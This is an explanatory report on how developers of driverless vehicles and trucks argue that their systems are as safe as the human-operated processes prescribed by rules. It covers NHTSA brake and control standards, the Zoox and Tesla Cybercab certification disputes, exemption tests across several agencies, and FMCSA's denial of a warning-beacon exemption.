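# Proving equal safety when an AI system replaces the process a rule was written for

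## Rules that prescribe a process and claims of equal safety

Safety rules often specify how people must do a job, such as which person checks the product, which control stops the machine, or which procedure comes first. An AI system that takes over the job usually cannot follow such a rule as written, because the person, control or procedure is no longer there. Regulators sometimes accept the system anyway if its developer can show that it is at least as safe as something that does follow the rule. The claim that it is at least as safe is called an equivalence claim, and the human task, check or control that the system takes over is called the replaced process.

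Car brakes are one example. New vehicles in the United States must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes and enforces. The standard for car brakes, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, requires "a foot control" for the service brakes, which slow a moving car. Zoox, a robotaxi company that Amazon owns, builds a car with no brake pedal because no human driver will ever operate it, according to the Federal Register's notice of the company's application to NHTSA, *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption*. An automated driving system (ADS), meaning hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, applies the brakes instead. Even if these brakes work very well, the car fails the standard, and a manufacturer generally may not sell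 a car that fails any standard that applies to it.

### Three kinds of rule

Proving equal safety is difficult because of the type of rule involved. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by whether the regulator steps in when a firm plans, when it acts, or when the results come out.

A prescriptive rule, or design standard, regulates a firm's actions by specifying which equipment, person or procedure it must use. The foot control is one such requirement. Slides by Coglianese give a more everyday example, an order to put up a hazard warning sign in a certain colour scheme. An official can check the sign at a glance, but a firm with a better way of warning people must still put it up.

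A performance standard sets the required result and leaves the means open. The brake standard also contains one of these: a car travelling at 100 km/h must stop within 70 metres in at least one of six attempts. That limit doesn't depend on how the brakes work, but the test method does. Testers measure the distance from the moment force reaches the brake control, they may push the pedal with no more than 500 newtons, and the car must pass using that control alone. A car without a pedal therefore cannot take the test as NHTSA wrote it. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed that, for driverless cars, the measurement start when the ADS sends its electronic braking command. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the agency regards the two starting points as functionally equivalent. Both leave out the time that a driver,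 or the software, takes to notice the danger and decide to brake. A car at 100 km/h covers nearly 28 metres in a second, so a one-second delay would lengthen a 70-metre stop on a real road by about 40 per cent without changing the test result.

A management-based rule requires a firm to study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and follow that plan. For example, under US Department of Agriculture rules from 1996, a meat or poultry processor must identify the hazards at every stage of production and the points where it can control them, such as a cooking step. For each point, it must set a limit, decide how often to check that limit, and write down what it will do when a check fails. Coglianese and Lazer note that the firm chooses the limits and the technology. The firm doesn't need approval in advance, but inspectors can review the plan and the records, and can find a violation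 if the plan is inadequate or if contaminated food leaves the plant.

Few real regulations are purely design standards or purely performance standards. A Mercatus Center paper quotes Coglianese and two co-authors, who treat the two as "end points along a spectrum of regulatory approaches". The brake standard's foot control requirement is at the design end, its 70-metre limit is near the performance end, and its test method is somewhere between.

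Equivalence claims arise mainly under prescriptive rules, because a developer has to argue that another means is just as good only when the rule fixes the means. A food plant that replaces a worker with a camera can rewrite its own plan, since using a worker was its own choice. A manufacturer under a pure performance standard only has to pass the test. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) recommend the management-based approach for AI itself because they consider fixed barriers unrealistic for this technology. Even if lawmakers take that advice, the older rules about pedals and inspectors will stay in force until somebody amends them.

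### How a rule comes to depend on a person

Some rules explicitly require a person to do a task. US law requires government inspectors in meat plants to look at carcasses and smell them, a practice that Coglianese and Lazer report is commonly called "poke and sniff" inspection. Other rules assume a person who needs to see. The brake standard requires a warning light in front of the driver and in the driver's clear view, and separate standards for wipers and defrosters exist so that a person can see out through the windshield. Requirements for hand and foot controls also assume a human operator. Some rules require a person's signature. US aviation rules, for example, require the person who approves maintenance work on an aircraft to sign the record. Other rules set a minimum number of staff, such as two pilots on an airliner.

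A rule's tie to the process it was written for can be easy to miss. The US standard for tyre information placards specifies a spot on the driver's side of the car. In the Federal Register (2026), NHTSA has proposed more flexibility for vehicles that have no driving controls and therefore no driver's side.

Whether the safety need behind a rule remains when the person is removed depends on how the rule is tied to that person. For wipers and defrosters, NHTSA thinks the need largely disappears. Its proposal to relax those standards reasons that systems meant to give a driver visibility "do not fulfill the same safety need" in a car without manual controls. The brake warning light is a harder case because somebody able to act still has to learn that the brakes are failing. NHTSA's proposal would move the light into view of every seat, though a passenger can do much less about it than a driver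 could. A signature records that a check took place and names a person who will answer for it. A software log can record the check, but it is far less clear that it can replace an accountable person.

### The five parts of an equivalence claim

For vehicles, the legal test is an "overall safety level at least equal" to that of a vehicle that meets all the standards; NHTSA used those words when it granted Zoox an exemption in July 2026. The word "overall" leaves room for a gain in one place to make up for a loss in another. It gives little help with what a developer must actually prove. For any replaced process, the claim comes down to five things:

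1. The system, or something around it, covers every safety function of the replaced process. A brake pedal slows the car, and it also lets a person in the car overrule whatever else is going on. A developer who removes it has to account for both.
2. The comparator is the right one. The comparator is the thing that the system must be no less safe than, such as a compliant vehicle or a human reviewer. A weak comparator makes almost any system look good.
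3. Measured performance falls short of the comparator by no more than the margin. The margin is the largest shortfall that still counts as equal, and the developer must fix it before the test. If human inspectors catch 95 faulty parts in every 100 and the margin is one part, the system has to catch at least 94.
4. The developer has found the new hazards that the system brings and has dealt with them. Two inspectors seldom make the same mistake at the same moment. A thousand copies of one program can.
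5. All of this stays true after approval, when the developer updates the software and the surroundings change.

A good result on one part does not make up for a failure on another. Suppose a robotaxi stops in 50 metres where a compliant car needs 65. That settles the comparison of brakes but does not show whether the robotaxi chooses safe places to stop. In July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about a pattern of their cars obstructing police and other first responders. A Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026), describes the letter and cases of robotaxis driving around stopped school buses and freezing at busy intersections. A stopping test could not have revealed these problems. They may be new hazards, or failures to perform functions of a human driver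 that nobody had listed, and it isn't always obvious which.

Complying with the old rule can also create a hazard. As Crowell & Moring point out, passengers in a driverless car could step on a brake pedal within their reach, by accident or on purpose, and interfere with the automated driving system. A developer can fairly count the removal of that risk in favor of its design when comparing safety. NHTSA's proposal also addresses a danger that hardly existed in cars with pedals, which is that a manufacturer might rely solely on commands from outside the vehicle to brake. It would require the system that controls the braking to be on board.

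### What a safety case is

These five parts have to be put together in a form that a regulator can examine, usually a safety case. *Safety case* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific operating environment. Regulators and engineers turned to safety cases after a series of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Railways, aerospace and defence now use them as well.

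A safety case starts from a main claim, for instance that a robotaxi is safe enough to carry passengers in a given part of a city by day. The writer splits this into smaller claims, such as that the car stops in time, recognises pedestrians, and pulls over when a sensor fails. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as track tests or driving records, and an argument for why that evidence is enough. Test results alone don't include this argument, which gives critics something specific to challenge. For example, a critic could accept that a thousand successful stops on dry tarmac are good evidence that the car stops in time on dry tarmac, but question whether they show that it would do so on ice.

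Arguments for equal safety seldom amount to proof. Their evidence only makes the conclusion more or less likely, and the developer who gathers it wants the conclusion to hold, so a regulator has good reason to look for what the safety case leaves out. A safety case is also, by definition, limited to one use in one environment, so a case made for Las Vegas does not carry over to a city with snow.

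A safety case argues that a system is safe enough, while an equivalence claim argues that it is as safe as the process the rule prescribes. A developer can build a safety case around an equivalence claim, but the case then takes its standard of "safe enough" from the rule and is only as good as the rule.

### Compliant, equally safe, safe

People often confuse three claims: that a system meets the rule, that it provides as much safety as the rule does, and that it is safe. Three hypothetical robotaxis show how each claim can be true without the other two.

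A robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat can meet every federal vehicle standard even if its software misses pedestrians at night, as long as it has equipment such as a brake pedal, wipers and mirrors and can stop within 70 metres. No federal standard yet measures how well an ADS drives, though Morrison told Reuters that he expects the first such standards by the end of the Trump administration. The existing standards protect people by giving an attentive driver the means to see and to stop, so a car without a driver can comply with them and still be dangerous and less safe than they were meant to ensure.

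A robotaxi without a pedal breaks the rule. On an unlit road where people driving compliant cars hit several pedestrians a year, a robotaxi that hits just as many is as safe as a compliant car, but neither is safe there.

A final robotaxi also lacks a pedal, so it fails the text of the rule. It needs 74 metres to stop from 100 km/h, which is outside the two-metre margin its developer allowed, so it also fails the comparison with a compliant car. But its operator runs it at no more than 20 km/h around a quiet business park, where it stops within a few metres. A compliant car would stop slightly shorter there, but the robotaxi is still safe enough for that job.

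The robotaxi on the unlit road has real counterparts. Coglianese and Lazer report that microbes on meat are difficult to detect by sight and smell. A machine that only matched the inspectors' sight and smell would let the same bacteria through. NHTSA makes a similar distinction in its proposal to drop the brake pedal. According to its press release *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, the revised standard would ensure that driverless cars can physically stop when commanded, while the agency works separately on requirements for how they behave in real traffic.

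Companies and regulators can disagree about whether a vehicle complies with the rules. Zoox had certified that its robotaxis met the federal standards, and in a letter to NHTSA it defended this as a reasonable reading of them. NHTSA held that the standards require hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors even if no one is there to use them. Zoox applied for an exemption in August 2025.

The grant that followed covers parts of eight standards and runs for two years from July 31, 2026 (NHTSA, 2026). Morrison told Reuters that the car's systems exceed what a compliant vehicle must achieve, but that the agency still wanted to be sure the ADS would operate properly. That same month, Zoox had recalled all 105 of its vehicles for a software update because they might not detect heavy smoke. None of the eight standards specifies what an ADS must recognise on the road.

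## Choosing the legal route

A developer whose system cannot follow a rule as written usually has six options, though some fields don't offer all of them. The developer can comply anyway, ask the agency to interpret the rule, certify compliance on its own reading, rely on an equivalence clause already in the rule, apply for an exemption, or try to have the rule changed. It makes sense to consider them in that order, because a developer who can use an early one may never have to prove equal safety.

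### Complying anyway

The simplest route is to keep the required equipment or person. Zoox (2022), for example, told NHTSA that it was testing its automated driving system on a fleet of retrofitted Toyota Highlanders, which come with pedals and a steering wheel. A company that keeps a car's controls does not need anyone to accept a claim of equal safety, and federal vehicle law sets no quota or expiry date for such cars.

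A company that keeps the required equipment gives up whatever it hoped to gain by removing it, and hazards such as a brake pedal within a passenger's reach remain. If a firm keeps a human reviewer only because a rule requires one, the reviewer may start to approve whatever the software proposes, in which case the firm still complies but the check no longer protects anyone.

Partial compliance also helps, because it leaves the applicant less to prove. Zoox reported that NHTSA's published tests for 20 standards could be run on its robotaxi as written. The tests for four more standards needed minor adjustments, and for three the company devised its own way of applying the controls.

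### Asking the agency what the rule means

Agencies often answer companies that ask how a rule applies to a new design. A company that gets a favourable answer doesn't have to measure its system against a comparator. The answer carries no quota, and other companies with the same design can read it. But the agency can change its mind later, and its answer can't go beyond what the wording of the rule allows.

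Zoox's letter gives two examples. In 1999 NHTSA considered a hybrid car whose engine could restart by itself in traffic. The transmission standard, in language from 1968, did not allow the starter to work while the car was in a drive gear, so the hybrid broke the rule on a literal reading. NHTSA interpreted the rule as covering only a driver's use of the starter and said it meant to update the text. In January 2016 the agency considered a standard that called for the service brake "to be depressed", and accepted that a BMW could apply the brake itself, without a driver's foot.

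NHTSA's best-known interpretation came a few weeks later. Google was designing a car with no steering wheel or pedals and had asked how the standards would apply to it. The regulations define a driver as the occupant who sits immediately behind the steering control, and nobody in Google's car would fit that definition. In a letter of February 4, 2016, NHTSA's chief counsel agreed to treat the self-driving system as the driver. Where a standard required the driver to do something, having the software do it could now be enough.

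This solved only part of Google's problem. NHTSA had no test to show that, for example, a tyre-pressure warning had reached a computer, and it said it could not accept a compliance claim it could not check. It also would not use interpretation to remove a requirement as specific as the foot brake, so Google would need an exemption or a new rule for that. In December 2020 the agency relaxed its position on tests, announcing that a careful manufacturer acting in good faith may certify a vehicle even if NHTSA cannot run the exact test procedure, but it kept the foot-control requirement.

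The hybrid and foot control cases show roughly how far interpretation can go. For the hybrid, NHTSA narrowed a sentence but kept its purpose. To accept a car with no pedal, it would have to ignore the words "by means of a foot control."

### Certifying compliance on one's own reading

US vehicle manufacturers certify their own vehicles and can sell them without prior approval from NHTSA, which checks afterwards. Many other fields lack this route. Aircraft makers, for example, must first get the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve their designs.

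The law bars anyone from issuing a certificate who, using reasonable care, "has reason to know" that it is false or misleading in a material respect (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). A manufacturer that meets this condition can start at once and build as many vehicles as it likes. But if NHTSA later rejects its reading of the rules, the problem affects every vehicle it has already put on the road.

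#### Zoox, 2022 to 2025

Zoox certified its robotaxi on June 30, 2022. In September NHTSA sent it a Special Order, a legal demand for information, and Zoox defended its reasoning in a November reply. Zoox argued that NHTSA should not treat a safety standard as requiring particular hardware, because the law defines one as a minimum standard of vehicle performance. It cited the hybrid and BMW letters as precedents for reading old text in light of its safety purpose, and the 2020 announcement as support for adapting tests.

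That reasoning is defensible where the text is ambiguous, but much weaker for the foot control, where the text is plain. The precedents also came from NHTSA, which decided each time how broadly to read its own rule, whereas Zoox made that decision itself.

In March 2023 NHTSA opened an audit to find out how far the certification depended on test procedures Zoox had developed alone and on Zoox's own decisions that certain standards did not apply to its vehicle (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2023). Inspectors examined two of the vehicles, and in December 2024 NHTSA sent Zoox a report listing multiple apparent noncompliances.

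Zoox gave way and requested an exemption in June 2025, but it did not concede that it legally needed one. In a footnote to its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), Zoox suggested that an interpretation would still be enough. NHTSA had already recognised that a driverless vehicle needs no driver's seat and can lack at least some manual controls. Zoox thought this could make the remaining requirements ambiguous, and that NHTSA could resolve the ambiguity by letter. It acknowledged that the agency considered an exemption the only route.

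NHTSA granted Zoox's request on August 4, 2025, under a section of the law that allows exemptions for purposes such as research and demonstrations, on terms the agency considers necessary. This section contains no test of equal safety. NHTSA had historically used it for imports, including 347 vehicles with an ADS that it exempted from 2016 through 2024 (NHTSA, 2025). In April 2025, the agency opened the programme to vehicles built in the United States. Zoox's permission lasted one year and covered only the vehicles on an agreed list. The company could not keep any fares, and it had to remove or cover every statement that its vehicles met the federal standards.

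Self-certification let Zoox run robotaxis on public roads in California and Nevada before it asked for the exemption. But Zoox spent about three years defending a certificate that it then had to cover, and it could not charge passengers until it won a different exemption in July 2026. NHTSA also never issued a final decision on whether Zoox's legal reading was right. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) gives the earlier exemption as the reason for closing the audit.

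#### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla has raised the same question on a larger scale. On September 3, 2026, it began commercial rides in Austin, Texas, in the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that the car met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, and its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000.

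Tesla is avoiding an exemption mainly because of the quota. The law limits an exempted vehicle to 2,500 a year, while chief executive Elon Musk's strategy depends on building millions of Cybercabs, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). The first 1,000 cars would already have used two-fifths of a year's allowance.

On September 10 NHTSA followed the audit with a Special Order containing 21 requests. Tesla had to answer under oath, and Lambert reports penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully. One request concerns the standards that Tesla believes do not apply to a car without a driver, and Lambert expects this argument to be the core of Tesla's defence. Another, described in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026), concerns whether Tesla used temporary controls to certify the car. If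 Tesla fitted a pedal for certification and then removed it, it could have violated the separate ban on disabling required safety equipment.

Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until October 30. Tesla replied, but Rivers reported on November 6 that the company had marked the entire file as confidential business information, so outsiders cannot judge its argument. Tesla aims to deliver the first Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026).

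Some developments favour Tesla. NHTSA acknowledged in its 2026 Zoox decision that no standard covers an ADS's driving. Rob Grant, a former executive at several driverless vehicle companies, told Axios that this helps Tesla certify its own car, because the quality of its camera-only driving system is not central to meeting the standards. He is probably right, but the missing foot control is a separate objection. NHTSA is also rewriting the standards that are obstacles for Tesla. It has eight rulemakings under way and hopes to finish in the coming months, but says that until then "existing standards remain in force". New standards would help with cars that Tesla builds afterwards, but would not settle whether the first thousand complied when Tesla certified them.

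### Using an equivalence clause

Some rules contain their own exception for equal safety. The FAA's rule on approving aircraft designs, 14 CFR 21.21(b)(1), allows a design that does not meet an airworthiness provision if other features compensate for the shortfall. The FAA makes the same exception in a special rule on preventing ignition in aircraft fuel tanks, published in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. For aircraft equipment, CustomsMobile's *Approval for deviation* reproduces a clause requiring the manufacturer to show that design features compensate for each standard it wants to depart from.

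When a rule has such a clause, a developer should normally use it rather than seek an exemption. The agency makes its decision as part of an approval the developer needs anyway, and the clauses set no quota or expiry date. This option exists only if the rule already includes a clause, and the foot-control requirement has none.

A clause may also exclude some requirements. The rule for space launches, which CustomsMobile's *Equivalent level of safety* reproduces, lets an applicant propose an alternative approach to most requirements, but the applicant must still meet the main limits on risk to the public.

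### Applying for an exemption, waiver or variance

If none of this works, the developer has to ask for permission not to follow the rule. This permission is called a variance in workplace law and a waiver in railway law. In trucking, a waiver lasts up to three months and covers a unique event, while an exemption can last five years.

The table compares the legal tests, including the equivalence clauses for aircraft and mammography. The vehicle wording comes from govinfo's *General exemptions* and the trucking wording from PolicyRisk's *Waivers, Exemptions, and Pilot Programs*. The other five rows give the law as it stood in 2025. Reactor applicants in particular should check for changes, because the president ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in May 2025 to overhaul its regulations.

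| Field and provision | Operative words | Burden | Time limit | Cap on numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, 49 U.S.C. 30113 | "overall safety level at least equal to the overall safety level of nonexempt vehicles" | Manufacturer supplies a detailed analysis; agency must also find a public interest | 2 years, renewable | 2,500 sold in any 12 months |
| Trucking, 49 U.S.C. 31315(b) | "would likely achieve a level of safety that is equivalent to, or greater than" | Applicant supplies a safety analysis and countermeasures; agency makes the finding | 5 years, renewable; decision due in 180 days | None |
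| Aircraft, 14 CFR 21.21(b)(1) | "compensated for by factors that provide an equivalent level of safety" | Applicant submits design, tests and calculations; FAA makes the finding | None | None |
| Workplaces, Occupational Safety and Health Act, section 6(d) | "as safe and healthful as those which would prevail if he complied" | Employer, by a preponderance of the evidence | None fixed; agency can revoke after 6 months | None |
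| Reactors, 10 CFR 50.12 | "will not present an undue risk to the public health and safety" | Applicant, who also needs special circumstances | None fixed | None |
| Railways, 49 CFR part 211 (test from 49 U.S.C. 20103) | "in the public interest and consistent with railroad safety" | Petitioner supplies safety data | Set in each grant | None |
| Mammography, 21 CFR 900.18 | "at least as effective in assuring quality mammography" | Applicant, who must also show why amending the standard is unsuitable | Set in each approval | None |

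The vehicle row gives the most general of four grounds for an exemption. The other three cover a manufacturer's economic hardship, new safety features and low-emission vehicles.

#### How strict the wordings are

Most of these tests compare the new arrangement with the old one, but the reactor test does not. An applicant must show that there is no undue risk and that special circumstances exist, for instance that the rule's underlying purpose can be achieved without applying it. Another accepted circumstance is a benefit to public health and safety that compensates for a decrease in safety, so a reactor could qualify despite being somewhat less safe in one respect than under the rule. The railway test sets no level of safety to match, so the agency has more room to be lenient or strict.

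The tests also require different degrees of certainty. If the evidence makes it 60 per cent likely that a system is at least as safe as the rule, an employer should get its variance, because a preponderance of the evidence means more likely than not. The trucking test uses the words "would likely achieve", so it would probably give the same result. A launch company would fail on that evidence because it must show equivalence "clearly and convincingly", the strictest wording among these rules. The vehicle law does not name a degree of certainty, so much depends on what NHTSA accepts as a detailed analysis.

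The baseline also differs. A workplace variance must match the conditions that would exist if the employer complied with the standard. A trucking exemption must match the safety that would be achieved without the exemption, which can be lower if people often break the rule. If one worker in five skips a required check, a machine exactly as good as the whole workforce would match the actual level of safety but fall short of full compliance.

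The scope of the comparison also matters. The vehicle test compares "overall" safety, while the aircraft test is tighter because the compensating features must make up for the specific provisions that the design does not meet. A workplace variance concerns the safety of the employer's own staff, so it does not establish that a robot is also safe for visitors.

Under trucking law, the agency needs only a forecast of equal safety to grant an exemption. It doesn't have to find that the exemption serves the public interest, though it must for short waivers. But it must revoke the exemption immediately if safety turns out lower than before. While the exemption lasts, states may not enforce conflicting rules against its holder, which helps companies whose trucks cross state lines.

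A trucking developer without enough data for the forecast can also use a pilot programme, which the agency runs for up to three years. The safety measures must still be designed to match the existing regulations. The agency must also plan how it will compare the results and include enough participants for statistically valid findings, so a pilot can produce the evidence that a later application needs. Railway law has a narrow counterpart for experiments with train crews' working hours. According to PolicyRisk, each waiver can last up to two years.

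### Seeking a change of the rule

A new rule is the only route that removes the problem permanently. It has no quota, doesn't expire, and covers every developer whose system meets its requirements, so the company that does the work also helps its competitors. But it is the slowest route, and the agency controls the pace.

Under the mammography rule, amendment is the normal way to change a quality standard. The Food and Drug Administration may approve an alternative to a standard only if the alternative applies too narrowly to justify an amendment, or if its expected benefit is so great that waiting for an amendment would put people's health at an unjustifiable risk. A company with software that every clinic could use would therefore have to argue that the wait would be dangerous.

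In most fields a developer can ask for a rule change and use a quicker route in the meantime. NHTSA did something similar in 1999, when it allowed the hybrid by interpreting the existing standard while planning to rewrite it. Zoox noted in its June 2025 request that it might shorten or extend the demonstration if Congress or NHTSA changed the rules.

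## Listing what the replaced process did for safety

Before a developer can show that a system is as safe as the process it replaces, someone has to list what that process did for safety. If the list omits a function, nobody will test for it, and people may discover the gap only after an accident. Commercial lawyers solved a similar problem for paper documents in the 1990s, and their method works reasonably well for safety rules.

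### What paper was for

By the early 1990s companies were exchanging orders and invoices by computer, but many countries' laws still required documents to be written, signed or original. In 1996 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Electronic Commerce, a text that countries can enact as their own legislation. The drafters used a "functional equivalent" approach, asking what purposes the paper requirements served and then how electronic methods could serve them.

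The guide that accompanies the Model Law lists what paper does. Anyone can read a paper document, it stays the same over time, each party can keep a copy, a signature can authenticate it, and courts and public authorities accept it. The drafters identified the core function of each legal requirement separately, rather than requiring every electronic message to do all of this. Where a law requires writing, an electronic message is enough if people can access the information and use it later. Where a law requires a signature, the method must identify the person and show that he or she approves the content, and it must be as reliable as the purpose requires. Where a law requires an original, there must be reliable assurance that nobody has altered the information since it took its final form.

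The drafters were careful not to demand more of the new method than of the old. A note in pencil can count as writing in some legal systems, so the Model Law does not require an electronic "writing" to be unalterable. Similarly, a safety regulator would demand too much if it required a new warning device never to fail when a gust of wind can knock over the old one. The drafters also accepted that some functions might not transfer. Putting a contract on paper, for example, makes people notice that they are committing themselves. Countries can therefore exclude particular requirements from the Model Law, and the guide mentions legally required warnings on certain products as a possible exclusion.

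The analogy is limited. A legislature can define an email as writing, but no definition can establish that a driver will notice a broken-down truck, so each function on a safety list also needs a measurement.

### How to draw up the list

The rule's text and history are the place to start. When US agencies issue a rule, they publish an explanation in the Federal Register that includes the problem they meant to solve and their answers to public comments. In the text, an exception shows where the agency thought the ordinary requirement would fail. If the rule permits several methods, whatever they have in common is probably what matters.

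The next step is to watch people do the job and ask them about it, because they usually do more than the rule requires. A worker who signs off a machine each morning may also notice a puddle of oil, or warn the next shift about a loose guard. Nobody records these things in the paperwork, but reports of accidents and near misses can help, since some describe a person preventing harm by stepping outside the procedure.

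The developer then has to restate each function as something a tester can measure. For example, "the inspector keeps the line safe" could become "the inspector stops the line within ten seconds of a guard coming open". Some functions, such as having a named person who will answer for a decision, are hard to measure. They still belong on the list, but the developer has to argue in some other way that the AI system fulfils them.

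The list should also include the hazards that the substitute adds. For each function, the developer should ask what the system needs to perform it, such as electricity or a clear view, how the system could fail without anyone noticing, and how people nearby might react to it. Any hazard that the old process created and the new one removes goes on the list too. The developer should then record whether the system performs each function, something else does, or nobody needs it any more, as NHTSA argues for wipers on a car without a driver.

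The developer usually writes the list and has an interest in keeping it short, while opponents have reason to keep adding to it. Publishing the list before testing starts would restrain both, because critics would have to name the functions they care about while there was still time to test them. For warning triangles, the developers tested first and received public comments afterwards.

### What warning triangles do

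The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration regulates interstate trucking in the United States. Its December 2024 notice, *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for an Exemption*, describes the rule for a truck that stops on a road or its shoulder for any reason except traffic. The driver must turn on the hazard flashers and, within ten minutes, set out three reflective triangles or at least six fusees (flares that burn on the ground). On a divided highway, the triangles go about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck. If the truck has stopped within 500 feet of a curve or the crest of a hill, the driver must place a device far enough back to warn traffic that cannot yet see the truck.

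These details say a good deal about the rule's purpose. The driver has to use the flashers as well as the triangles, so the triangles must be there for something that ordinary lights on the truck don't provide. Triangles and fusees look nothing alike, but both stand on the road away from the truck and neither draws on its battery. The text supports four functions:

1. Warning at a distance. Approaching drivers learn about the truck before they reach it. A tester can measure how far back they slow down or move over.
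2. Warning beyond a curve or hill. The device stands where drivers can see it even though the road hides the truck. The measurement is the same, but the tester needs bends and crests sharp enough to hide a truck.
3. Warning at night. Triangles reflect headlights and fusees give off their own light, so the tester repeats the measurement in the dark.
4. Warning without power from the truck. An electrical fault may be the reason the truck has stopped. A tester can cut the power and see whether the warning continues.

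Watching a driver at work suggests a few more functions. The driver chooses where to put the triangles, allowing for any bend in the road, and can stand one up again if it falls over. Drivers understand a triangle to mean a stopped vehicle, whereas flashing amber lights also appear on tow trucks and road-repair vehicles. A triangle on the road also works even if the truck is on its side, and regardless of the trailer's height.

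Drivers emphasize distance. Michael Eaton, commenting on a later application, wrote that the core function was "not simply visibility, but advance warning distance", according to Land Line, a magazine published by the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents small trucking businesses. A light on the cab of a tractor-trailer is roughly 60 feet ahead of the trailer's rear end, so on a divided highway it is about 260 feet beyond the farthest triangle. A car at 65 miles an hour covers that distance in 2.7 seconds. To give equal warning, the light must be visible from 260 feet farther away than the triangle. A bright lamp may well achieve that on a flat, straight road, but not around a blind bend, where the road blocks the view.

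Placing the triangles is itself hazardous, because somebody has to walk along the road to do it. Waabi, which develops driverless trucks, told FMCSA that this was "extremely dangerous", especially at night and in bad weather. In Land Line's *Autonomous vehicles the driving force behind warning device study* (2026), the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents the officials who license drivers, says the walk creates a hazard that "may exceed the risk posed by the stopped vehicle itself". Triangles also take time to set out, while a light can come on at once.

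Lights on the cab add other hazards. They can lose power, a trailer can hide them, and the software may fail to switch them on. Drivers might mistake them for something else, and some commenters warned that drivers might get used to them and stop paying attention.

### The 2023 application and its two studies

Waymo and Aurora, two developers of automated driving systems, applied for a five-year exemption in January 2023. They wanted to replace the warning triangles with flashing amber lights above the cab's side mirrors, facing forwards and backwards, because a truck with nobody on board has no one to put out a triangle. They also needed relief from a rule that requires a truck's exterior lamps to burn steadily. The exemption would cover any company running trucks with a Level 4 system, which needs no human driver within the conditions its developer designed it for.

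They submitted two studies from 2022 that compared beacons with triangles. For the first, Waymo paid the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to test 48 people on a closed track, half by day and half by night. Participants came upon a stopped truck on the shoulder, in the lane ahead, and on the shoulder after a curve. The researchers recorded whether each person detected the truck, recognised it and responded properly. They concluded that participants preferred the beacons as a signal that a truck had stopped.

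Aurora carried out the second study on Interstate 45 in Texas. Sensors on a truck parked on the right shoulder recorded how more than 7,000 passing vehicles behaved. The drivers didn't know they were being studied. Staff tested the beacons and then the triangles for eight minutes each at four places (a straight stretch, a left curve, a right curve and a spot beyond the crest of a hill), once by day and once at night. Aurora reported that the two devices had similar results for the share of drivers who responded, the distance at which they responded and the share who moved over.

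The designs complement each other. The researchers could ask people on the track what they had seen and which device they preferred, while Aurora observed people driving normally at full speed on the interstate, with no reason to be especially alert.

FMCSA received 51 public comments, of which 25 supported the exemption, 25 raised concerns and one was neutral. The supporters included the American Trucking Associations and the National Fraternal Order of Police. Among the critics were transport unions, OOIDA, road safety groups and a body representing makers of vehicle lighting. Waymo and Aurora replied to the critics in two and a half pages, without further evidence, that both studies included curves, that developers could install two separate power supplies, and that a beacon would come on immediately. The immediate warning is a real advantage. Aurora's 7,000 vehicles in just over two hours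 come to about 55 a minute, so on that road some 550 vehicles could pass a stopped truck before the driver's ten minutes were up.

### Why FMCSA refused

FMCSA denied the application in December 2024. It decided that the studies fell short on several functions and so did not show that safety would likely be equal.

On warning at a distance, FMCSA objected that neither study included a truck with no warning device. If 60 out of 100 drivers move over for a truck with beacons, 60 for one with triangles and 59 for one with neither, the two devices are equal because neither does much. Some drivers on the interstate may also have reacted before they came within range of Aurora's sensors, which would hide any difference in how early they responded. Aurora found a response rate 2.75 per cent higher for beacons overall, but FMCSA noted that triangles did slightly better in five of the eight combinations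 of place and light. The beacons could still lead overall if their advantage was larger, or traffic was heavier, in the other three.

Curves were the most serious problem. By day on the test track, 12 of 12 drivers detected and recognised the truck after the curve when it had triangles, but only 9 of 12 did when it had beacons. FMCSA called this significantly worse. With so few drivers, all three misses would fall on the beacons' side by chance about one time in nine, so the result is weak evidence, though it fits what the geometry predicts. The curves were also probably gentle. FMCSA found that the speed limit on Aurora's left curve was 75 miles an hour, which is too high for a blind bend.

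The night results at the track's curve were unclear because the study's tables didn't show whether drivers had missed the beacons once or twice. On the interstate, the beacons drew slightly fewer responses in three of the four night conditions.

Participants in the track study reportedly found the beacons easier to see, but when asked which device better signalled a stopped truck, 8 out of 10 of those who answered chose triangles. Being seen and being understood are separate functions, so a developer who lists only "visibility" will not test whether drivers understand the signal.

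Neither study tested a loss of power. People switched the beacons on in both studies, so neither showed that an automated system would do it. FMCSA also found no evidence about trailers taller than the cab or a truck lying on its side, and neither report described the weather.

FMCSA's remaining objections were to the scope of the request. Waymo and Aurora had asked for permission to use "any configuration of similar effectiveness", anywhere in the country, for an unknown number of companies. The agency described this as "unspecified carriers using unspecified equipment on unspecified vehicles" and doubted it could monitor such an exemption. It said an exemption for a better-defined beacon, used by named companies in particular places, was still possible.

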